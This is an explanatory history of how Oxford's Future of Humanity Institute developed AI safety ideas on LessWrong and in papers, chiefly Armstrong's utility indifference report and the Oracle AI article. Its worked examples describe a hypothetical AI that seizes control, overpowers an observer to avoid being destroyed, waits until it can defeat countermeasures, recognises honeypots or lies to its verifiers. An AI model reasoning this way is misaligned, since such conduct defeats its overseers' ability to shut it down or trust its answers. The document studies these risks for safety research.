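# From LessWrong posts to Oxford papers: how the Future of Humanity Institute published AI safety ideas, 2011–2017

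## Which people and institutions were involved?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at Oxford University, open from 2005 to 2024, whose staff studied humanity's long-run prospects and the dangers to them, including artificial intelligence. From about 2010 a small group at FHI, above all the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, worked on AI safety, the study of how to build AI systems that do not cause serious harm. They did a fair part of this work publicly on the discussion forum LessWrong and later published much of it as papers.

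In outline, an author posted an idea on LessWrong, often half finished, commenters criticized it, and colleagues fixed what they could before a report or paper followed, sometimes years later. Some posts never became papers, and not all papers began on the forum. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that an in-house study group discussed drafts of *Superintelligence* (2014) while Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, was writing it, and that several research papers came out of those meetings.

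### FHI and the Singularity Institute

Bostrom, a philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, the benefactor of a new Oxford school for research on the problems of the century. The first grant covered three years. FHI started with three salaried researchers besides the director. Sandberg, who was on the staff, remembers strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as papers, though he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. One member complained in a LessWrong comment that because the institute lacked unrestricted funds, it had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work in return.

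Much of FHI's early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. AI became central between 2009 and 2012. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential), and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly on AI. It then hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers, which Sandberg dates to 2011 and 2012. The university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough quotes the institute's closing statement on "increasing administrative headwinds".

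The other institution was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was not part of a university. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it took its new name in 2013. Its subject was "friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are good for people, but for most of its history its staff also worked on strategy, community-building and courses in clear thinking. At a meeting with outside critics in October 2013, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that MIRI would now concentrate on technical research because the Center for Applied Rationality, the Centre for Effective Altruism and FHI had taken over the other work. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of that meeting.

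That description, with strategy done at Oxford and mathematics in Berkeley, where MIRI had its office, is only roughly right. Armstrong's best-known work at Oxford is technical, and Muehlhauser mentioned at the same meeting that he was starting a reading group at MIRI for the nearly complete draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about strategy.

### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on how to reason better that started in November 2006. A notice from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), names Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey among the founders and describes the blog as "part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute". Sandberg also counts the blog among FHI's early outreach.

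In Overcoming Bias' *About*, the bloggers list several organisations as "supporting" the blog, but add that none of these paid them to write and that none necessarily endorses their views. A few dozen people wrote for the blog, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute. Hanson taught at George Mason University and was also a research associate of FHI until it closed, according to the university's *Robin D. Hanson*. FHI helped to launch the blog and lent it its name, and FHI's director took part, but nothing here shows that FHI paid for the writing or set an editorial line. The bloggers' account dates from 2013 or later, when the blog had become Hanson's own and he may have had some reason to stress its independence.

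According to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he also used Overcoming Bias to teach the habits of reasoning he thought the work required, hoping to find and train people who could do it. In February 2009 his posts there became the seed material for LessWrong, a new site where readers could also publish. The first plan was for readers to vote on posts at LessWrong and for the chief editors to move the good ones to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the front page.

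A test version of LessWrong opened on 26 February 2009. In the announcement, which the *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that some of the plans had changed after "further discussion among Robin, Nick, and myself". Nick is Nick Bostrom, the director of FHI, so he had at least some say in the forum's design. On 5 March the site opened posting to anyone with more than 20 points of "karma", the score that a user earns from other readers' votes. A few weeks later *Less Wrong: Progress Report* reported 12,428 comments on 113 articles, or about 110 per article, which is more than most academic authors get on a draft.

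LessWrong's original About page, from the version of the site that ran from February 2009 to March 2018, still carried FHI's name in the line "brought to you by the Future of Humanity Institute". It added that neither FHI nor Oxford necessarily endorsed anything on the site. Trike Apps, a software company, hosted and maintained it. LessWrong was therefore not strictly Oxford's forum or the Singularity Institute's, but people from both had set it up, which counts against the claim that Yudkowsky created the study of AI risk alone.

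### The people

Armstrong is the most important author for what follows. His starting date at FHI is unclear. Sandberg dates Armstrong's appointment to 2011, but Armstrong's *Utility indifference* is number 2010-1 in the list of technical reports in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*. Sandberg may be dating only the post in technical AI safety, in which case Armstrong could have worked with the institute in another capacity before. According to the list of reports, Armstrong wrote or co-wrote six of the twelve numbered reports FHI issued from 2010 to 2017.

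He also belonged to both institutions at once. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give two addresses for Armstrong, FHI in Oxford and MIRI in Berkeley, and one for Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher at FHI. (The title page has the year 2015, but the paper became public in 2017, and the later sections date it by that year.)

Bostrom directed FHI throughout its existence. Anders Sandberg, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm, was there almost as long and wrote the institute's final report. Toby Ord, a philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity, worked mainly on ethics and existential risk. A photograph near the start of Sandberg's history shows these three with Armstrong and two colleagues in a seminar room, in front of the whiteboards that Sandberg calls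 the institute's "shared brains". Comments on LessWrong remain public, but corrections made at a whiteboard are recorded only if the author thanks someone for them, so the public record probably understates what colleagues in the building contributed.

Carl Shulman is hard to place on either side. He was a researcher at the Singularity Institute and later a research associate of FHI. He joined Overcoming Bias as a co-blogger in 2012, and he, Armstrong and Bostrom wrote a report on AI races in 2013. Dewey, the second of the two technical appointments, worked on how an AI might learn its goals instead of having them written in by hand.

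Yudkowsky, who was based in the United States, had dealings with Oxford well before LessWrong. He spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, and he and Bostrom wrote a chapter together on the ethics of AI. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, came to MIRI's workshops. According to Muehlhauser, by October 2013 Christiano was turning a result from the November 2012 workshop into a journal article. The result concerned how a reasoning system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Nate Soares joined MIRI in 2014 and became its head the next year. He was first author on *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper about AI systems that let their operators correct them, which he wrote with Benja Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher who worked with the Singularity Institute, wrote with Armstrong on the history of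 AI predictions.

### Posts, reports, workshop papers and articles

These people published in four main forms, and the forms differ mostly in who reads a text before the public does.

Nobody reviewed LessWrong posts before they were published. An author needed only enough karma, which was 20 points for the main area and 2 for the discussion area, meant for topics "not yet ready or not suitable" for the main one. A vote on a comment or discussion post was worth one point and a vote on a main post ten, so a newcomer needed twenty net votes on comments and discussion posts before posting in the main area. After publication, readers voted and commented, and editors promoted posts they thought good to the front page. This kind of review is quick and can be severe, but no one is obliged to do it and authors are free to ignore it.

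The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) published its technical reports under its own name and numbering, without outside referees, so a report number guarantees only that the institute was willing to put its name to the text. The institute described these reports as papers "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal. They vary widely. *Utility indifference* has five pages, while a 2008 report on copying a human brain into software has 130.

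Workshops are small meetings attached to larger conferences, and their organisers ask a few researchers to read each submission. The readers usually have some weeks to send short comments, and there is rarely a second round. The organisers want a good discussion, so they can accept unfinished work. Journals are slower and stricter. An editor sends the article to referees, normally anonymous specialists, who may reject it or demand changes, and the author revises until the editor is satisfied. A referee can therefore force an author to answer an objection, which a commenter on LessWrong cannot.

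A single text could appear in more than one of these forms. The 2013 report on AI races became a journal article in 2016, and Bostrom's 2016 report on openness in AI development became one in 2017. Authors also put papers on public preprint servers, where moderators check that a paper is on topic but no referee judges the argument. Papers also cited the forum. Armstrong and Levinstein note that people who find that their AI has failed to start will probably just try to turn it on again. Rather than discuss this difficulty at length, they cite two posts from LessWrong's discussion area in a footnote.

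From 2015, some of the more mathematical posts appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a separate site that MIRI had opened for technical research. It had far fewer contributors than LessWrong. Armstrong posted on both, so the first version of an idea from those years may be on either site.

### Utility functions and expected utility

Most of the papers treat an AI as an agent with a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. A higher number means that the agent prefers the outcome. As a rule, however, an agent cannot choose outcomes directly. It chooses actions, and an action may lead to several outcomes, each with some probability. The agent therefore ranks actions by expected utility. For an action *a*, it multiplies the utility of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

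EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory, and its utility is the number of paperclips it makes today. It can use an old machine, which makes 100 for certain, or a new one, which makes 200 with probability 0.6 and jams with probability 0.4, making none. The old machine has an expected utility of 100. The new one has an expected utility of 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120, so the AI uses it despite the risk of making none.

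The AI's choice depends only on which total is higher. Doubling every utility and adding 7 changes the totals to 207 and 247, but the AI still chooses the new machine. Unfortunately, anything the designers cared about but left out of the function doesn't affect the choice either. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the goal of filtering spam from an account is compatible with shutting down the whole internet.

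Designers can, however, change the choice by changing the numbers for only some outcomes. If they subtract 30 points from every outcome that involves the new machine, perhaps because it is noisy, the new machine's expected utility falls to 0.6 × 170 + 0.4 × (−30) = 90. The AI now uses the old machine, even though it has the same information and calculates in the same way as before.

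## How did a forum post on indifference become an FHI technical report?

In a paperclip factory, taking 30 points off every outcome that involves the new machine works because the designers know which outcomes they dislike. In 2010 Armstrong looked for a change to the utility function that needed much less knowledge. He wanted to make an AI indifferent to how one chosen event turned out, without changing anything else about the AI. He described the idea in a LessWrong post, along with a mistake Bostrom had already found and a fix for it, and then wrote it up as an FHI technical report.

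### The observer and the explosives

Armstrong's example is an observer ready to press a button that blows up the AI if it tries to seize power. A capable AI would learn of this and either hide its intentions better or get control of the detonator first, so the precaution would only add a step to its plan. Armstrong proposed removing the AI's reason to take that step.

In the post, the AI can cooperate, defect (try to take over) after getting control of the observer, or defect and leave the observer alone. Distracting the observer counts as control. If the observer notices a defection and presses the button, this starts a quantum measurement, X, which gives 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*. The explosives destroy the AI if X is 1 and fail to go off if X is 0. Armstrong also assumes that a takeover can fail for ordinary reasons, and that it fails a little more often if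 the AI also has to deal with the observer.

| The AI's choice | Business as usual | AI in control | AI destroyed | Takeover fails for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect and control the observer | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Defect and ignore the observer | 0 | 0.99(1 − *p*) | 0.99*p* | 0.01 |

Armstrong left the utilities as letters, but numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose the AI assigns a utility of 100 to being in control, 50 to business as usual, and 0 to destruction or failure, and that *p* is 0.999. The expected utility is then 50 for cooperating, 98 for defecting with control of the observer, and about 0.1 for defecting without it. The AI therefore overpowers the observer and will almost certainly win.

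Armstrong's filter, his name for a rule that turns one utility function into another, changes only the utility of destruction, setting it to 100, the same as being in control. Ignoring the observer is now worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, whatever *p* is, while controlling the observer is still worth 98. The AI therefore defects without touching the observer, and the explosives destroy it with probability 0.99 × 0.999, or about 98.9%. Because *p* no longer affects the AI's choice, the designers can set *p* as close to 1 as they like.

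The filter can make an AI defect when it would otherwise cooperate. If business as usual were worth 98.5 instead of 50, the unfiltered AI would cooperate, since it could get at most 98 from defecting, but the filtered AI would defect for 99. One commenter worked out that an AI in this example always defects unless business as usual is worth more than 99% of the value of being in control. In a later discussion, Armstrong accepted the general point that the explosives still protect people but no longer deter the AI. He suggested adding a second batch of explosives to which the AI was not indifferent, to serve as a threat while the first batch remained a safeguard.

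The toy example doesn't need a random measurement, because the button could simply set off the explosives. In a realistic case, however, designers without the measurement would have to tell the AI to act as if there were no explosives, and it is hard to specify what the world would be like without them. It is much easier to specify that X = 1 should count the same as X = 0, provided that both results are possible. Armstrong also conceded that the example was naive, because designers who knew the utilities this well would just set all of them to zero except the one for cooperation. He intended the filter for utility functions too complicated for people to follow.

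### Bostrom's counterexample

With such a function nobody can point to the outcome "AI in control" and copy its utility. There are a great many possible worlds, a world being a complete course of events, and nobody knows which of them are good or bad. Armstrong's first general filter therefore worked with averages. He put all worlds with X = 0 in one set and all worlds with X = 1 in another, and took the expected utility of each set, EU₀ and EU₁. He left the X = 0 worlds as they were and changed the utility of every X = 1 world *w* to

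U(*w*) − EU₁ + EU₀

If the X = 0 worlds average 40 and the X = 1 worlds average 10, every X = 1 world gains 30 points. Both sets then average 40, so the AI has no reason to prefer either result. This adjustment doesn't require anyone to judge individual worlds.

In the post, Armstrong credited Bostrom with pointing out that extra information could break the indifference. The counterexample has four equally likely worlds. W₀ and W₀′ have X = 0 and are worth 2 and 0, respectively. W₁ and W₁′ have X = 1 and are both worth 0. The X = 0 worlds average 1 and the X = 1 worlds average 0, so the filter adds 1 to the value of each X = 1 world.

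| World | Result of X | Original utility | With one average for all worlds | With averages inside each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₀ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| W₀′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| W₁′ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At first the correction works, since both results now average 1. But suppose the AI learns something before the measurement that rules out W₀′ and W₁′. That leaves W₀, worth 2, and W₁, worth 1, so the AI prefers X = 0 and again has a reason to tamper with the detonator. The opposite news would make X = 0 worth 0 and X = 1 worth 1, and the AI would then prefer to be blown up. The filter averaged over worlds that the AI could later tell apart, so the correction works only while the AI learns nothing, and an AI planning a takeover will presumably learn a good deal.

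In the comments, Armstrong gave a more concrete case of the same kind. An AI is indifferent to being destroyed if it has a backup copy. Its utility is 2 in every world except the one where it is destroyed without a backup, where its utility is 0. The original filter adds 1 to the utility of both worlds in which the explosives go off, so destruction is worth 3 with a backup and 1 without. If the AI then discovers that it has no backup, it prefers survival, which is worth 2, to destruction, which is worth 1.

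Armstrong grouped the worlds by what comes before X. Two worlds belong to the same group if no observation the AI could make before X would distinguish them. The formula stays the same, but the averages are now taken over one group at a time. He had considered pairing each X = 1 world with a particular X = 0 world, but gave this up because worlds keep diverging after X and there is no sensible way to decide which world with a destroyed AI corresponds to which world with a triumphant one.

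In Bostrom's example, the AI can find out before X whether it is in one of the worlds marked with a prime, so the worlds are split into two groups. In the first group, W₀ and W₁ have averages of 2 and 0, so W₁ is raised to 2. In the second, W₀′ and W₁′ both have averages of 0, so nothing changes. Whatever the AI learns before the measurement, it then compares 2 with 2 or 0 with 0. In the backup case, the same procedure adds 2 to the utility of destruction without a backup and nothing to that of destruction with one, so every world ends up at 2.

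If the AI could not get the information until after X, all four worlds would form a single group and the old values 2, 0, 1, 1 would apply again. They would be harmless, because by then the AI could no longer influence the measurement.

### The definitions and proofs

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, made the repaired filter more rigorous. He starts with a set Ω of all possible worlds and a utility function *u* over them, and calls the subset in which X happens Ω<sub>X</sub>. He then groups the worlds in Ω<sub>X</sub> into equivalence classes, with two worlds in the same class if they have the same history up to X. The post had grouped worlds by what the AI could observe, and had mentioned only as an ideal that the worlds in a group should also be indistinguishable in theory. The report groups them by their actual history, whether or not the AI has observed it.

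Each class E has a part E₀, where X = 0, and a part E₁, where X = 1. U(E₀) and U(E₁) are the average utilities of the two parts, weighted by probability. The new utility function *v* is then:

- *v*(ω) = *u*(ω) if X never happens in the world ω;
- *v*(ω) = *u*(ω) if ω is in E₀;
- *v*(ω) = *u*(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if ω is in E₁.

The report defines an agent as indifferent between two sets of worlds if their average utilities are equal. Shifting probability from one set to the other then doesn't change the agent's expected utility, so the agent has nothing to gain from it.

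Proposition 2.2 is that *v* is indifferent between E₁ and E₀, or V(E₁) = V(E₀), where V is the average computed with *v*. The proof is short. Nothing has changed in E₀, neither the utilities nor the probabilities, so V(E₀) = U(E₀). In E₁ every world's utility has changed by the same amount, so the average has changed by that amount too:

V(E₁) = U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀) = V(E₀)

This holds before the AI has learned anything. Theorem 2.3 is the stronger claim that an agent maximising *v* will make the same decisions before X whatever the value of *p*. Everything the agent learns before X is a fact about the history so far, which all the worlds in a class share, so new information either rules out the whole class or leaves it intact. In Bostrom's example, by contrast, the news removed half of each set over which the original filter had averaged.

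Under the theorem, the agent treats a pressed button as if the detonator were certain to fail. The agent may well still care whether anyone presses the button, because worlds in which X never happens keep their old utilities.

Lemma 3.1 extends the proposition from single classes to any collection of them. Armstrong uses it to argue that the AI could begin with rough groups and refine them later. In Bostrom's example, the rough values 2, 0, 1, 1 and the refined values 2, 0, 2, 0 both give an average of 1 for either result of X, so refining the groups does not change what the AI had calculated for all four worlds together. People who have only a crude, readable version of the AI's utility function could also use the lemma as a test, by checking that the two averages agree on any sets of worlds they can tell apart.

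The lemma requires *p* to be the same in every class. Suppose there are two equally likely classes, worth 2 and 0 after filtering, and X = 1 has a probability of 0.9 in the class worth 2 but only 0.1 in the class worth 0. Across both classes, the X = 1 worlds average 1.8 and the X = 0 worlds average 0.2. The filter would therefore fail the crude test even though it works inside each class. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays fixed, and partly because an AI might work out in advance that an ordinary event could not come out as 0. The average over the X = 0 worlds would then be zero divided by zero, and the program might do anything.

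Even with a good choice of X, someone has to sort the possible worlds into classes. Armstrong thought people were unlikely to manage this and that the AI would be much better at it. But he called it potentially dangerous to leave the task to an AI that was improving itself and its picture of the world at the same time.

The proofs contain several slips. At the end of the theorem's proof, Armstrong gives the probability of X = 0 as *p* − 1, which is negative unless *p* is 1. In the proof of the lemma he repeats this mistake and also writes (1 − *p*)/*p* where his own equation gives *p*/(1 − *p*). In the theorem he promises the same decisions "for different values of X" when he means different values of *p*. None of these slips affects the results. The inverted fraction, for example, appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The report was never refereed, and a referee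 would probably have caught at least the negative probability.

### The lottery objection

The most determined criticism on LessWrong came from a commenter who thought the filter would make an AI behave absurdly. If he were indifferent to dying tomorrow, he argued, he would buy a lottery ticket and arrange to die if it lost. He would then survive only if he won, and since death was supposed to count the same as survival, it would count the same as winning.

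Armstrong and another commenter replied that this compared the wrong things. Dying after a loss has the same utility as surviving after a loss, so suicide gains nothing. The critic was unconvinced and gave a numerical example. A ticket loses with probability 99%, for a utility of −1, and wins with probability 1%, for a utility of 99. Playing is therefore worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, the same as not playing. But if the player has committed to dying after a loss, he survives only in the worlds where he has won. The critic claimed that the filter would give the worlds where he died a utility of 99 too, making the plan worth 99.

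He then stated the objection in the post's own terms, which made it a more serious problem for Armstrong. In his example, he learns at midnight whether anyone has tried to kill him, and he is indifferent to that event. Beforehand, he builds a helper that plays a lottery at 11 p.m., tries to kill him if it loses, and otherwise pays him the winnings at 1 a.m. He then shuts his eyes and covers his ears. Because he observes nothing before midnight, the post's definition puts all the possible histories in one group. In most of the worlds without an attempt on his life, he has won the lottery, and the filter raises the value of the other worlds to the average of these.

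Armstrong answered by pointing to the report, which he called his most recent version of the idea. In the report, X is a quantum measurement inside the detonator, not the attempt on someone's life, and it happens only after somebody triggers the device. By the time the helper triggers it, the lottery is already lost, whether or not the explosives go off. The filter compares those two outcomes with each other, not with the winning worlds, where X never happens.

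Using the critic's numbers, suppose a losing ticket is worth −1 if the detonator fails and −1,000 if the player dies. The filter raises the −1,000 to −1, while the winning worlds, which are outside Ω<sub>X</sub>, stay at 99. The plan is again worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, so committing to die gains the player nothing. To make the trick work, the player would have to influence the quantum probability itself, which Armstrong dismissed as "superscience".

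The critic withdrew the objection. He blamed part of his confusion on the post, which defined the groups by the AI's observations, but most of it on his own careless reading of the text outside the formulas. Armstrong replied that the exchange had reminded him why he had put certain things into the formalism. The report's wording seems better here. Its separate category for worlds without X, which the post lacks, blocks the plan by itself, and grouping by history would stop a player from gaining anything by closing his eyes.

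During the same exchange, Armstrong changed his mind about bribes. He first wrote that a later promise of a reward for dying, or for surviving, would break the indifference. On reflection, he thought the filter would cancel the effect of any such promise made before X. A reward for X = 0 raises U(E₀), and the formula adds the same gain to the X = 1 worlds. A reward for X = 1 raises U(E₁), which the formula subtracts. He thought the only bribe that would work was a reward for ceasing to be indifferent.

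### Changing the beliefs instead

Another commenter proposed changing the AI's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence, instead of its utility function. The designers would give every world with X = 1 a probability of zero and scale up the probabilities of the worlds with X = 0 so that the total stayed the same. The AI would be certain that the explosives could not go off, so it would ignore them.

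Armstrong agreed that the behaviour would be the same, but he disliked making the AI believe something false. A very intelligent AI might deduce that people had tampered with its prior, and why. It would also still prefer X = 0 to X = 1, so it might try to correct its beliefs. And if X came out as 1 and the AI survived, it would know that an event it considered impossible had happened. This last problem mattered for a use Armstrong already had in mind, which was making a question-answering AI indifferent to the effects of its answers.

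The proposal was useful mainly because it made the filter easier to understand. The commenter then based an objection on it. An AI that behaves as if the explosives were harmless still has good reasons not to alarm the observer, who might call the power station or press some other button. It would keep cooperating until it could survive every countermeasure people had, and then defect.

This objection is harder to answer than the lottery one, because the commenter accepts all the mathematics and disputes only the numbers in the table. Armstrong had assumed that ignoring the observer was the safer plan, with a 1% chance of failure against 2% for controlling the observer. If an alarmed observer can do other things, the chance of failure when ignoring the observer might be 5%. Ignoring the observer is then worth 95 to the filtered AI and controlling the observer 98, so the AI goes back to controlling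 the observer. Armstrong partly conceded the point. He thought the explosives might still make a small difference, since the AI could spend time disarming the other safeguards first and so give people a warning, but he admitted that the example "wasn't ideal". The commenter agreed that the idea was worth keeping in mind.

Several readers had a more basic complaint, which was that the filter works on a utility function that someone can find in the program and edit. If the designers can do that, the readers asked, why not check whether the function favours good outcomes? And if the AI's goals are spread through a mass of internal calculations, what is there to filter? Armstrong had a fair reply to the first question. Designers can know exactly what a function is without knowing what kind of world it will lead to, and the filter only requires them to know the function. He did less to answer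 the second question. In the report he is open that the method requires access to *u*, but he does not resolve the difficulty.

One reader thought the whole apparatus was unnecessary, because an AI could just set the utility of being stopped equal to its current expected utility of carrying on, and update the figure as it learned more. Armstrong objected that others could exploit an agent whose utility function kept changing by trading with it at a profit each time its preferences shifted, and that the agent would remove the feature when it improved itself. But the two had misunderstood each other. The reader meant a fixed function under which only the number for being stopped changed. Armstrong apologised for the confusion, but insisted that even a fixed rule had to compare worlds with the same beginning, or Bostrom's problem would return.

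### What changed between the post and the report

The post and the report both date from 2010. The report has no month on it, but the order is clear enough from the lottery discussion, where Armstrong linked to the report as the newer version while the argument was still going on. FHI's web page for the report is dated 16 December 2015 because that is when the institute put up the page.

The order of events matters for judging what the forum contributed. The only correction Armstrong credits to anyone came from Bostrom, his Oxford colleague, before the post went up. The lottery objection, at least in its final form, came after the report's definitions were already online, so it tested them but cannot have produced them. An earlier comment may have prompted Armstrong to tighten the wording, but he does not mention one, and the report contains no acknowledgements.

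The report mainly added precision, through the equivalence classes, the separate treatment of worlds in which X never happens, a definition of indifference, and the proofs. It dropped the table of outcomes, Bostrom's counterexample, and the credit to him. It's a pity the counterexample was cut, because readers new to the equivalence classes have no simple case showing why one average for all worlds is not enough. The report also leaves out the objections from the thread, including the good one about other countermeasures.

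Both versions consider an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own program and perhaps its own goals. In the post, Armstrong was fairly optimistic. He thought an AI that started with a filtered utility function and changed it to serve its goals better would probably adopt another filtered one, though he noted that indifferent AIs have weaknesses other AIs lack and so might lose out in competition. In the report, he adds that applying the filter twice does no more than applying it once, because the averages already agree after the first time. But he is also more cautious. The AI might drop the filter if, for example, another agent threatened to blow up every AI that had one. Or it might keep the filter but defeat its purpose by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where X never happens. He concludes that maintaining indifference in a self-improving AI would take great care.

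Someone then posted the report's opening paragraphs on LessWrong, remarking that the site had not yet linked to it. No post had, but Armstrong had linked to it in the comments on his own posts. He thanked the poster and said he should have posted it himself.

The new discussion raised practical questions that the report leaves out. One was whether the AI would simply blow itself up, since that is easier than any other task. Armstrong said it would not, because the filter gives destruction the value of a failed explosion, not the other way round. The AI therefore has no reason to seek destruction unless someone adds one, for instance by promising to donate a dollar if it presses the button. One reader warned that the shutdown could be messy. The AI might take charge of aircraft or nuclear plants after it knew that people were about to destroy it, because it would plan as though it were going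 to survive. Armstrong answered that this was still better than letting the AI take over. When asked about the AI's successors, he said he thought it would build the same indifference into them, since it had no reason to want them to care about something it did not care about itself.

The LessWrong wiki page *Utility indifference* describes the method as a defence against an AI becoming unfriendly and credits the mathematical models to Armstrong of FHI. Armstrong returned to the idea several times, and his *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) adapted it for agents whose utility functions change as they learn.

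## How did the Oracle AI article reach Minds and Machines?

Armstrong's 2010 report on indifference lists as "upcoming" another FHI paper on Oracle AI, meaning an AI built only to answer questions and not to act in the world in any other way. The paper came out two years later in *Minds and Machines*, a peer-reviewed journal on philosophy and AI. It isn't based on any single LessWrong post. People had argued about question-answering AIs on mailing lists and blogs for years, and the FHI authors knew some of those arguments, but they seem to have written the paper in parallel with discussion on LessWrong rather than developing it from posts there.

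### From four authors to three

The 2010 report credits the upcoming paper to Armstrong, Bostrom, Ord and Sandberg. In 2011 a shorter paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, went to a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Armstrong apparently wrote it alone, since the acknowledgements begin with "I" and thank Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord. Its bibliography no longer lists Ord among the longer paper's authors, and neither text explains why.

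*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gave the full analysis in 26 pages. The article went online in June 2012 and into print that November. The date of acceptance is less clear. The conference paper describes the article as "accepted by Minds and Machines", with the year 2011, but Oxford's repository entry gives 24 May 2012 as the date of acceptance and 1 June as the date of publication. Perhaps the editors accepted the article in 2011 subject to changes, and the later date belongs to the final version.

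Referees' reports are normally private, so it is hard to tell what the referees asked for. The subtitle changed slightly, from "using and controlling an Oracle AI" in 2011 to "Controlling and Using an Oracle AI" in the journal, an order that suits an article mostly about control.

A few months earlier, in the same volume of the journal, Bostrom (2012) had argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, an Oracle's high intelligence does not guarantee that it is harmless.

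### What came from the forums

Question-answering AI was already a familiar proposal before LessWrong existed. In *Dreams of friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) complained that someone came up with it every now and then, usually adding that such an AI would need no goals. He replied that it would need at least the goal of answering questions, because finding a good answer among all possible ones requires deciding what to learn and how to think. A powerful system pursuing even this goal could do harm, for example by filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions.

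Yudkowsky often heard a second proposal, which was to forbid the AI to affect the world except through its answers and to give every other effect a utility of minus infinity. He pointed out that a spinning hard drive already moves things outside the room slightly, through gravity, so every action would have an expected utility of minus infinity and the AI would have no basis for choosing between them.

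His third objection was that building an Oracle is as hard as building a friendly AI. If people can ask the Oracle for the program of an AI that always does the right thing, and it answers correctly, it must already contain a full account of the right thing.

A comment under *Dreams of Friendliness*, evidently by Yudkowsky himself, links this discussion to Oxford. He writes that because Bostrom thinks the Oracle concept might be important, he himself reconsiders every year or so how much safety it would provide. He adds that Bostrom is one of the few people he does not disagree with lightly. Bostrom's interest in Oracles therefore predates both Armstrong's report and LessWrong.

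According to LessWrong's wiki page *Oracle AI*, Bostrom was the first to suggest the name. Neither the page nor the earlier versions of that sentence in its edit history give any evidence for this. The 2008 comment is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. Even if Bostrom suggested the name first, that wouldn't show he had the idea first. In the conference paper, Armstrong notes that "AI-in-a-box" is another common term, and he cites experiments from 2002 in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded three of five people to let him out.

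Armstrong also wrote about Oracles on the forum. The wiki page lists two of his posts from about 2011, one on brain emulations and Oracles and one titled "Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI, in a nutshell", which drew 61 comments. The second title states one of the conference paper's main claims. The posts may have helped him sharpen that claim, but the project had begun by 2010, so it cannot have started with them.

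### Three kinds of control

Both papers sort the possible precautions into three groups. Capability control limits what the Oracle can do, learn or send out. Motivational control gives it goals that make it harmless. Checks and balances are ways to catch it behaving dangerously before it does much damage.

Armstrong regards physical confinement as necessary and fairly well understood, and he trusts simple barriers more than clever ones. He also suggests limiting the Oracle to three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, so the Oracle has little room to influence its readers. But the total grows with every question, and twenty answers can form 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different sequences. Resetting the Oracle after each run would stop some long-term plans. Armstrong expects less from limiting what it reads, because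 people cannot tell how much a very intelligent system will infer from a question.

The best check is to verify a random sample of answers. The operators ask only questions they could solve themselves, given enough time, and choose which answers to verify after the Oracle has given them, so the Oracle cannot behave well only when it is being tested. Armstrong thinks a thousand verified answers would give a pretty good estimate of its trustworthiness. This is true if the Oracle lies often. If 1% of its answers are false, the chance that a thousand random tests find none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. But one lie at the right moment may be all that matters, and if the Oracle lies only once in 10,000 answers, the chance that the tests find nothing is about 90%.

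He is less confident about leaving temptations in forbidden places to see whether the Oracle takes them. This may be useful early in development, but a superintelligent Oracle would recognise the trap. He also considers asking several different Oracles the same question without letting them communicate. A lie would succeed only if they all told the same one, so each might do better to tell the truth.

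Armstrong expected most progress in motivational control, where designers can write rules, train the AI with human feedback, or give it a utility function. Rules require definitions of things people rarely define, including space, time and the Oracle itself. For example, an Oracle might accept that it is not a crime to painlessly kill someone who would die within a microsecond anyway, if this serves some other good. This seems fairly harmless, but it becomes dangerous if the Oracle redefines its clock to count millennia as seconds.

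Training avoids many such definitions, since a system can learn a concept that nobody could write down. But the designers cannot easily check what it has learned, and it may learn which responses please the people who reward it. A utility function is easier to check but much harder to write. Armstrong draws on his report on indifference here, mainly for a way to stop the Oracle from caring how its answers affect people.

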